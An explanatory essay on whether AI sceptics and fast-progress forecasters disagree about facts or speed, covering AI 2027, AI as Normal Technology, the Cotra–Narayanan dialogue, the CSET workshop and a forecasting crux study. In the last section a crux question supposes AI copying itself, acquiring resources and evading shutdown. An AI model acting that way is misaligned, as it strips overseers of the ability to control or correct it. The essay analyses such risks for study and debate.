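# Disagreement about near-term AI progress: is it about the facts or about the speed?

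## The two groups and the five things they can disagree about

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text, including computer code. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", which use a model to carry out a task in many steps. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who build, study or comment on these systems have argued over how capable they are and how quickly they are improving. Fast-progress forecasters expect AI to match or exceed experts at most mental work within roughly a decade, with large effects soon after. Sceptics doubt the claims about present systems, the speed the forecasters expect, or the predicted effects.

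Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two groups disagree about the facts or only about how fast AI will progress. This is partly because neither group holds a single position, and the sceptics agree with each other on rather little.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, doubts companies' claims about the systems they already sell. His main complaint, made in November in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), is that language models are unreliable, which he thinks a series of studies showing poor returns confirms. A system that gets a task right nine times in ten can do well in a demonstration, but someone still has to check every result. Marcus allows that the models may be getting better, but thinks they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in.

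Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, grant that models write fluently, score well on tests and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but deny that this adds up to general intelligence. The concession became more important in late November, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One commentator's report does not show that mathematicians accept the proof. But even if it stands, Marcus could accept it and still not trust the same system to handle a company's invoices unsupervised.

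Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the route. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different kind of system. Marcus holds a version of this view. The journalist Felix Stephan, in *KI-Kritiker Gary Marcus*, reports Marcus's claim that language models have technical limits that no amount of data will remove. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough, and in 2022 he called for a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, meaning rules that programmers write by hand. Someone who thinks the route is wrong can still accept that a current model drafts contracts well while denying that any successor of the same kind will run a law firm.

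Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the word "sceptic", and it doesn't fit them well. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both transformed societies. Their central prediction is that the transformative effects of AI will take decades, because change passes through four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage: language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it, and adaptation would be software tailored to each person. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last.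 Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

Rapid gains in capability would therefore not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people in 2025. They found this strange, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either.

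They are also sceptical about what AI systems will be able to do, not only about the effects. They think AI research is nowhere near producing systems that improve themselves, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These claims could be wrong even if their scepticism about effects is right.

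### The fast-progress forecasters

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed statement of the opposing view. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and tells a month-by-month story of how this might happen. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

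AI research done by AI drives the story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on models that speed up its own research, so each model helps to build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues express this help as a "progress multiplier", which covers improvements in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance, but not growth in computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027, when OpenBrain obtains a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Over the rest of that year, AI systems overtake all humans at all tasks.

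The step from 3 to 4 looks small beside the workforce that produces it. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of the new model, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The gain is limited because coding is only part of research and extra coders bring diminishing returns. So both groups expect bottlenecks, but they disagree about how much those bottlenecks slow progress.

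The year in the title, 2027, was the team's mode when the scenario came out, meaning the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, very roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A reader can therefore accept the thesis and still think 2027 too early. Rejecting the thesis would mean rejecting the mechanism or pushing it back by decades.

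Leaders of AI laboratories expect much the same but give less detail. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes the opposite view to Marcus and LeCun on how to reach it. According to Infobae, he said on a podcast in February 2026 that computing power, data and the amount of training matter most and that clever new methods matter little, a hypothesis he had held since 2017. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI systems could be building their own successors within a few years.

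These people sell the product, and Marcus suspects that a simple story about scale helps them raise money, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. That reason doesn't apply to Kokotajlo's team, who have no model to sell and insist that the talk of superintelligence is not just hype.

### Why "facts or speed" is a false choice

People who disagree about speed can also be disagreeing about facts, because the rate at which something has already happened is a fact. For example, enthusiasts often share a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Netflix or Facebook did, and take it as proof that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a year later the figure had apparently only doubled, to 200 million, and that trying out a chatbot is different from reorganising one's work around it.

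Future rates of progress are facts like past ones, except that nobody can look them up yet. Saying that the two groups disagree "only about speed" therefore means that they disagree about a fact, without specifying which one. Splitting the disagreement into five questions is more useful.

| Question | What it concerns | A sentence that a sceptic affirms and a fast-progress forecaster denies |
|---|---|---|
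| Level | What AI systems can do at a given date | Today's systems cannot do most of what an office worker does at a computer. |
| Validity | Whether a test measures usable skill in real work | A top score on programming tests is weak evidence that AI is close to doing a programmer's job. |
| Rate | How fast the level changes | AI systems have improved only modestly over the past two years. |
| Shape | Whether the rate will rise, hold or fall, and whether there is a ceiling | More data and computing power will not bring language models up to human experts across the board. |
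| Effect | What follows in the economy and society once AI reaches a given level | Even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, the large effects will take decades. |

Hardly anyone agrees with all five statements. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with the ones about validity and effect, and could do so without taking a position on the one about rate. Marcus would probably agree with most of the statements in the table, although his November essay relies mainly on the ones about level and rate.

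Level is harder to settle than it sounds, because a claim about it is incomplete without a success rate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that new models had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. Marcus would not accept that claim, but the two would have to agree on what "doing" a task means before they could compare figures. It could mean that a model succeeds once in several attempts, that it usually succeeds, or that it succeeds so reliably that nobody needs to check.

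To measure level, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark may consist of several hundred faults in real software, each with automatic checks that a correct repair passes, and the score is the share of faults that a model repairs. Psychologists say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what people take it to measure. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup, in *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024), that AI benchmarks lack it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the bar exam. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates, but the exam relies heavily on knowledge of the subject, where language models are strong, and tests little of what lawyers do for clients. So two people can accept the same score and draw opposite conclusions. Forecasters also take account of the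 gap between test tasks and real work. Kokotajlo and colleagues added an estimate of it before predicting when their superhuman coder would arrive, but how wide the gap is remains in dispute.

To measure rate, the forecasters prefer the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The model itself may need only minutes. A series of these horizons gives a doubling time, and the AI 2027 team based their dates on one. A sceptic can accept that the doubling time is correct for METR's tasks but doubt that it holds for any others, which is again a disagreement about validity.

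Shape is harder to judge, because a curve that will flatten next year and one that will not can look identical today. Marcus and LeCun expect the present kind of system to hit a ceiling. Kokotajlo's team expect progress to accelerate once AI does the research, though not without end. In their worked example, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then raises the progress multiplier to 100. The requirement now halves every 3.65 days (365 divided by 100), but perhaps only five to ten times, over a few weeks or months, before research runs into physical limits and diminishing returns. Acceleration of this sort means research reaches those limits sooner, but it does not change them. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this arithmetic, because they think the binding limits lie outside the AI system, in the work of building it, deploying it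 and fitting it into institutions, and that a better technical design does not remove them.

Questions about effect call for a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Two people can agree that if it rains on Saturday, there is a 90% chance the match will be off, and still disagree about whether it will rain. Similarly, someone who thinks it absurd that AI could do most office work by 2030 can still forecast what would happen to employment if it did. Comparing people's answers shows whether a disagreement about the economy is really about capability. Sometimes it is. For example, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two author teams agree that very strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology.

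Different evidence should also change each group's mind. A dependable office agent would count heavily against Marcus's view but not at all against Narayanan and Kapoor's, because they would wait to see what organisations did with it. This makes their view hard to refute in the short run, and a critic could fairly complain about that. In a footnote to the guide, they do concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

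### Disputes over words

Some of the disagreement may be about words rather than facts. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means, and his paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a way to detect one. It begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because "go round" may mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal, or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

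Chalmers's test has three steps. First, the parties stop using the contested word. Next, they look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original argument, so that agreeing on it would lead them to agree on the rest. If they find one, their disagreement is substantive. Otherwise, the argument was probably about the word. When people argue over what X is, Chalmers suggests replacing X with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition, and seeing what they still disagree about. The test can fail when a language has no other words for the matter. This isn't a problem for "AGI", since anyone who uses the term can describe tasks instead.

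The term "AGI" badly needs the same treatment. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says that AGI has already arrived. According to R&D World, he means an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars (AGI₁). Brockman puts himself "70 to 80% there", and he means AI that can handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, if unevenly (AGI₂). Quattrociocchi and colleagues keep to what they regard as the original meaning, which is robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones (AGI₃), and they deny that any system has it.

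Huang and Marcus seem to contradict each other because they use "AGI" in different senses. Huang asserts only AGI₁, and he gives 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia, while Marcus denies AGI₃. They disagree only about the word unless Marcus also thinks the popular app is impossible.

Brockman and Marcus, by contrast, would still disagree without the word "AGI". Brockman affirms that "Within a couple of years, AI will handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer", and Marcus would deny it. The word "handle" can be tested in the same way, because Brockman admits that performance will stay uneven and Marcus cares most about dependability. A more specific version is "AI will complete 99 in 100 ordinary office tasks correctly with nobody checking". They might turn out to be closer on that claim than they sound. If they still disagree, they disagree about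 level and rate, which can both be measured.

Chalmers insists that a dispute is verbal or substantive for particular parties, never for a sentence in the abstract. So the remark that the AGI debate is "just semantics" is roughly true of one pair here, but false of the other pair and of the two author teams. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. Kokotajlo's team think that automating AI research is such a threshold, and they can say so without using the term "AGI".

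The term "language model" causes similar trouble. In November 2026 Marcus accused the companies of hiding that they no longer rely only on enlarging their models. They also surround them with conventional software, called the harness, which gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Marcus considers this the hybrid AI he had called for. Infobae cites the accidentally published code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It runs to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop. That share does not show how much of the system's skill comes from the infrastructure. If Marcus and Amodei stopped asking whether the result is "still" a language model, they could agree that the model and harness together do things that neither does alone. They would still disagree about what produced the gains,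 but researchers can test part of that by running one model in several harnesses.

The word "normal" has also invited misinterpretation, as predicted by a reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been the better title. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads them as expecting a gradual path to AGI, or something very like it, over a few decades, and questions how "normal" could cover that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that impacts may arrive gradually at first, and even that the pair's policy conclusions may be right. Apart from the word, it disagrees with them about whether the effects will stay gradual and whether people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs.

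## What opponents found when they compared views directly

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on using AI to do AI research. Sayash Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Over two days they and others looked for questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a joint essay. The two author teams revised it until it represented their views and published it in Asterisk that November.

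The search may have failed because the teams expect the same next few years, or because the statements they compared were too vague to show where they differ. The essay contains some real agreement and some statements that vague.

### What the two teams agree on until 2029

The shared predictions differ a good deal in how much they commit anyone to.

| Shared prediction | How firmly the teams put it | What would count against it |
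|---|---|---|
| Most existing benchmarks will saturate in the next few years | They all believe it | Experts still beating the best systems on most of these tests around 2030 |
| By 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will match the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" | Nothing |
| At the end of 2029 AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | None of them "would be that surprised" | Nothing |
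| Strong AGI won't arrive before 2029 | "Probably" | Its arrival in 2028 |
| In early 2029 AI can't independently discover new science | Almost no hedge | One clear discovery |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | "Will" in the heading, "could" in the text | Decades of modest effects |

People can call an event possible whether they give it a 5% or a 90% chance. We therefore learn very little about whether the teams agree from the predictions about the full set of benchmarks and about booking flights. But nobody who was certain of the outcome could have signed them, whether a sceptic who thought that language models would never match experts on these tests or a forecaster who was sure of dependable assistants by 2029.

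Both teams say strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, but "probably" covers a wide range of odds. By strong AGI they mean AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for it, Larsen gave 2033 and Lifland gave 2035. With a median of 2030, Kokotajlo could easily put the chance of strong AGI before 2029 at a third, and his team admit that they only barely agree with the shared statement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so their figure must be far lower.

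Some of the common ground also depended on the essay's timing, because the forecasters had by then moved their dates later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the same three medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. With a median of 2028, Kokotajlo could hardly have signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The common ground would shrink if the forecasters moved their dates earlier again.

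The most substantive point the two sides agree on is that most benchmarks will soon saturate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems are on course to match experts at exam-style questions, repairing real software and small research projects, but they still doubt the validity of such tests. Kokotajlo's team think the gap between scores and usefulness is smaller, and they treat two sets of research and software tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

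Some of these predictions already look too cautious. The teams gave ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, as an extreme example of a test that AI might saturate by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. With the more favourable harness, then, a system got close to the maximum score before the period the teams had named, though one test doesn't confirm a claim about dozens.

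The prediction about new science is more doubtful. By 2026 even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus granted that models had solved some open problems in mathematics, and in late November Mowshowitz reported a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The teams could reply that a human shared the credit for that proof, so the AI did not work independently, and that mathematics needs no laboratory. Both replies are fair, but they narrow a prediction that both teams had made and that was meant to hold until 2029.

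The flight-booking claim is consistent with either outcome, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it. Marcus's main complaint that November was still unreliability, which suggests at least that dependable assistants had not ended the argument.

The two teams read the same public results and judged them at the same time, so they could easily be wrong in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between opponents whose mistakes we would expect to differ.

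The two teams still disagree widely about the longer run, though both expect AI to stay a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, speeding up research without transforming it. That expectation is in some tension with *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold well before it can do everything people do. In a footnote, Kokotajlo's team add that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which leaves the point partly open. They also think AI will probably stop making spectacular mistakes on ordinary errands within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

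The two sides disagree most about where strong AGI could come from. Kokotajlo's team think that current developments are leading towards it and that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, for example by enlarging language models. They think it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

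The teams still agreed on policy, which takes up six of the essay's eleven points, and a government could act on those points without first deciding who is right about 2035. For example, they want independent auditors to examine advanced systems, and they don't want current AI to control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also think rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

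### Does learning in the real world set a speed limit?

Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan compared their views at length in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years and with little warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was already defending the idea of a feedback loop at the time.

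Narayanan gives the example of an agent that books travel. The agent will meet cases that its developers did not foresee, and it has to fail at some of them before it can learn to handle them. Those failures happen when real organisations use the agent for real tasks, so the developers must wait for them. But customers don't want the agent to practise on them. The more serious a mistake would be, the longer they hold back, and the fewer cases the developers see. Narayanan accepts that a system can learn to handle odd cases, without programmers always having to write special rules for them, but he thinks that much of the learning will have to happen on the job.

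Narayanan thinks some agents worked earlier than others because their mistakes do less harm. OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web and writes a report, and a reader can ignore a bad paragraph, whereas a shopping agent's mistake can waste the user's money. Both kinds of agent take many steps on their own, but Narayanan found the research tools more useful.

In reply, Cotra pointed to transfer learning, which means using what a system learned in one setting to do better in another. Companies can produce practice material in games, computer code and simulations as fast as their computers allow. If skill carries over from these to messy real tasks, the system needs far fewer real cases. She imagined that 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples that an AI lawyer needs from 10 million to 10,000. At 10,000 real cases a day, collecting them would take one day instead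 of 1,000, so the speed limit would hardly matter.

The dispute is about how well skill transfers, which is a factual question. Narayanan agreed, and said that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his thesis. He also conceded that the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably need not take long to close, although he thinks it probably will. Cotra suspects that most of that gap comes from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. A system that gained those abilities might become dependable in many jobs at once.

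Nobody could point to a good measurement of transfer. To test it, a researcher has to know that a task was missing from the model's training, and AI companies don't publish what they train on. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model could learn a language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of an attempt, but it had stopped well short of fluency. Narayanan had run a small test of his own by playing rock-paper-scissors with a model. He let it move first, won every time, and asked it why he was so good at the game. One answer was that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. The model missed that players are supposed to move simultaneously, which a chat doesn't allow. Narayanan said his view would shift if better reasoning made up for such gaps in context. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini identified that he was choosing moves to beat it but still got confused about the turns.

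Cotra then asked what else would change his mind. He said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He said it would also be a big shift if a general assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and he wanted to use it for emails and flights. But in November 2025 he signed the statement that unreliable flight booking in 2029 wouldn't surprise him, so he had evidently not seen such an agent by then. Marcus's complaints a year later are weak evidence that there was still no such agent.

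Narayanan would be most convinced by an experiment that developed a real-world ability wholly or mostly in a laboratory. He mentioned driving a car, planning a wedding and talking to a client to draft an effective legal complaint. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened, because a company could train an assistant largely in simulation and release it without disclosing how much real experience it had needed.

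Events have come closest to a scenario Cotra proposed, in which she had full access to what goes on inside AI companies and saw AI systems reach the level of team leader, handle purchasing and move significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Cotra was worried about this kind of rapid rise. However, people supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The report meets part of Cotra's description, since it covers research but not purchasing or money, and it comes from the company itself.

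He named other observations that bear on policy more than on speed. If automated attackers gained on automated defenders as AI improved, he would accept that there might be a level of capability at which to slow development. Better hacking tools alone wouldn't show this, because defenders can use them too. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. If a controlled trial showed that AI could guide schoolchildren through making smallpox, he could support some form of pause, provided it would keep that ability from attackers.

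Narayanan and Cotra still interpret the lack of a good personal assistant differently. Narayanan sees it as a sign that deployment is hard. Cotra fears that companies will focus on automating research and do only enough product work to keep investors interested, because a much better system could build the assistant later. She thinks a good assistant may not appear until shortly before everything changes. Narayanan thinks the companies have had to work harder on products than they wanted to.

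Cotra pointed out that they were also sometimes asking different questions. Narayanan thinks about when AI will have changed most of the economy, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and courts. Cotra asks where the first explosive consequence will appear, and a single company or criminal group could cause that without waiting for slower adopters. The economy could change over decades, as he expects, and a disaster could still happen in the third year, as she fears.

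Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting enough warning. He thinks that progress is continuous by default, that researchers can help keep it continuous by measuring the right things, and that without continuity policymakers would face arguments like "aliens might land here tomorrow". The last reason concerns what governments can sensibly act on and doesn't make a sudden change any less likely.

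### Why fresh evidence may not settle the matter

The CSET workshop considered the same dispute as it applies to AI research itself, where the speed limit might be weakest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently, and the organisers distinguished four such pictures.

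In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement helps to produce the next. AI might make research 20% more productive at first, then ten, a hundred and a thousand times as productive. At that last rate, a year of research takes less than nine hours. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but progress is so fast that the obstacles are soon overcome.

The "fizzle" model has the same feedback loop, but each improvement speeds up research less. A made-up example shows how small the difference between the two models is. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and every improvement makes the next one twice as much work. If each improvement also triples the speed of research, the second takes eight months, the third takes a little over five, and all later ones arrive within three years of the start, however many there are. If each makes research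 only 50% faster, the second takes sixteen months and the third takes about twenty-one. Progress slows down in this second case even though AI may be doing almost all of the research.

A third picture comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a whole system gets when engineers speed up only one part of it. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 80% of research time, and AI makes them instantaneous. The other 20%, perhaps devising new research programmes or operating data centres, takes as long as before. Research as a whole becomes five times faster (1 divided by 0.2), which is the most that speeding up coding and experiments can achieve. In this picture, people stay closely involved and the pace remains manageable.

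In the "expanding pie" model, unlike in Amdahl's law, the human part of the work can grow. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. For example, once AI can run a thousand experiments overnight, someone may have to work out which results to trust, a job that barely existed when a team ran three a week. Progress may be very fast in this model, but people remain central to it.

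All four models begin in much the same way, with AI doing more of the research each year and the research going somewhat faster, so Anthropic's figure of 26% of work automated fits all of them. That percentage doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which would distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. It also doesn't show whether the human tasks stay the same or keep changing, which would distinguish Amdahl's law from the expanding pie.

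Toner and colleagues mainly found that both groups hold assumptions that protect their expectations from contrary evidence. In 2025, for example, advanced models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, something most office workers do without thinking. People who expect slow progress can see this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence and have hit a bottleneck. People who expect fast progress can blame the tools that connect the model to the screen, and expect its performance to catch up with its underlying ability once those tools improve.

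Neither response is unreasonable, and the same observation can widen a disagreement between two careful people. Suppose Ann gives fast progress a 70% chance and Ben gives it 30%. Ann expects the tools to be poor either way, so she thinks the mouse trouble is 80% likely if progress is fast and 90% likely if it is slow. Ben puts those chances at 30% and 90%. When they learn of the trouble, Ann's 70% falls to about 67% and Ben's 30% falls to about 13%. Both have followed the rules of probability, and the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 55.

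The explanation about tools can be tested in principle. Researchers could keep the model the same, give it a better interface and measure how much its performance improves. A large gain would support Ann and a small one would support Ben. But after a small gain, Ann could still say that the new interface isn't good enough. The test only works if Ann says beforehand which interface would satisfy her and how large a gain she expects, and Ben says what gain would change his mind.

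The two groups also disagree about evidence that seems to favour fast progress. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and people who expect an acceleration think that each automated task helps to automate the next. The other group replies that AI first does the easier tasks, those with a clear description and a clear way to check the result. If so, rapid progress only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner. Until the research reaches such an obstacle, an observer can't tell whether one exists.

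Better measurements would help, but the most useful ones may not be available until late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder. From bottom to top, the rungs are engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of research. They knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two. The groups disagree about the upper rungs, and there may be little data on those until shortly before AI can do everything. As a partial remedy, the organisers suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next.

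Participants nevertheless agreed that collecting such data was worth the effort. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparation now, although they differed widely on how likely it is. As with the claims in Asterisk, agreement is easy to reach because the claim is only that an explosion is possible.

Workshop participants disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies even if AI completely automated its own research. Some found it self-evident that such a system would succeed at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, which is the speed limit Narayanan described. Toner and colleagues say the answer depends on sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, and on how far a field relies on experiments that people must run one after another because each result shapes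 the next. A drug trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to respond, however clever the system that designed it. Simulations can remove some of these delays, and one company employee at the workshop had used AI to produce around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Cotra and Narayanan had left open whether skill gained in these environments carries over to real work.

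These three exchanges are less independent than they look. The Asterisk essay and the CSET report came out of the same workshop, Narayanan took part in both the essay and the dialogue, and the report's diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie are adapted from Kapoor. Marcus and LeCun, who doubt the whole approach to building AI, wrote none of them. The exchanges therefore mostly show where people disagree when they already take rapid progress on benchmarks seriously.

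### An earlier search for cruxes

Two years before the workshop, a larger study tried to measure how much any single observation would change people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 "skeptics", who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity by 2100, and 11 "concerned" participants, who thought the danger substantial. As a group, the skeptics did not doubt that AI would become very capable. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped choose the concerned group.

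The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

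For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. Suppose a participant sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If AI could do this by then, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. Her estimate if it could not must then be about 15.7%, because 35% of 28 plus 65% of 15.7 is about 20.

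A good crux must be both uncertain and important. An event that would terrify someone but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening is a poor crux, because she will almost certainly learn nothing from it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated how much learning the answer to each question would be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty, as a share of the reduction from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The question in the example scores about 2%, which was typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

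Neither group changed its forecasts much. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they had been encouraged by how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts changed so little, because each group described the other's main arguments well in a final survey.

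The best shared crux was whether METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and, if it happened, would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

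Logic explains some of this stubbornness. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. If she expects her estimate to move in a particular direction, she should move it now. Similarly, if two people knew of an observation that was likely to bring them together, they would already disagree less. A failed search for strong cruxes is therefore weaker evidence of closed minds than it first appears.

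Differing expectations about near-term capabilities explained little of the disagreement about risk. The sceptics expected more progress than the concerned group. Their median probability that AI would reach a set level of coding skill by 2030 was 70%, against 65% for the concerned group, and they gave a 20% chance that it would solve novel mathematical problems, against 10%. Both groups' mathematics forecasts were probably too low, given what even Quattrociocchi and colleagues concede about open problems, although the exact wording of the question could matter. Faster American economic growth, averaging at least 4% a year, would not have changed either group's median forecast.

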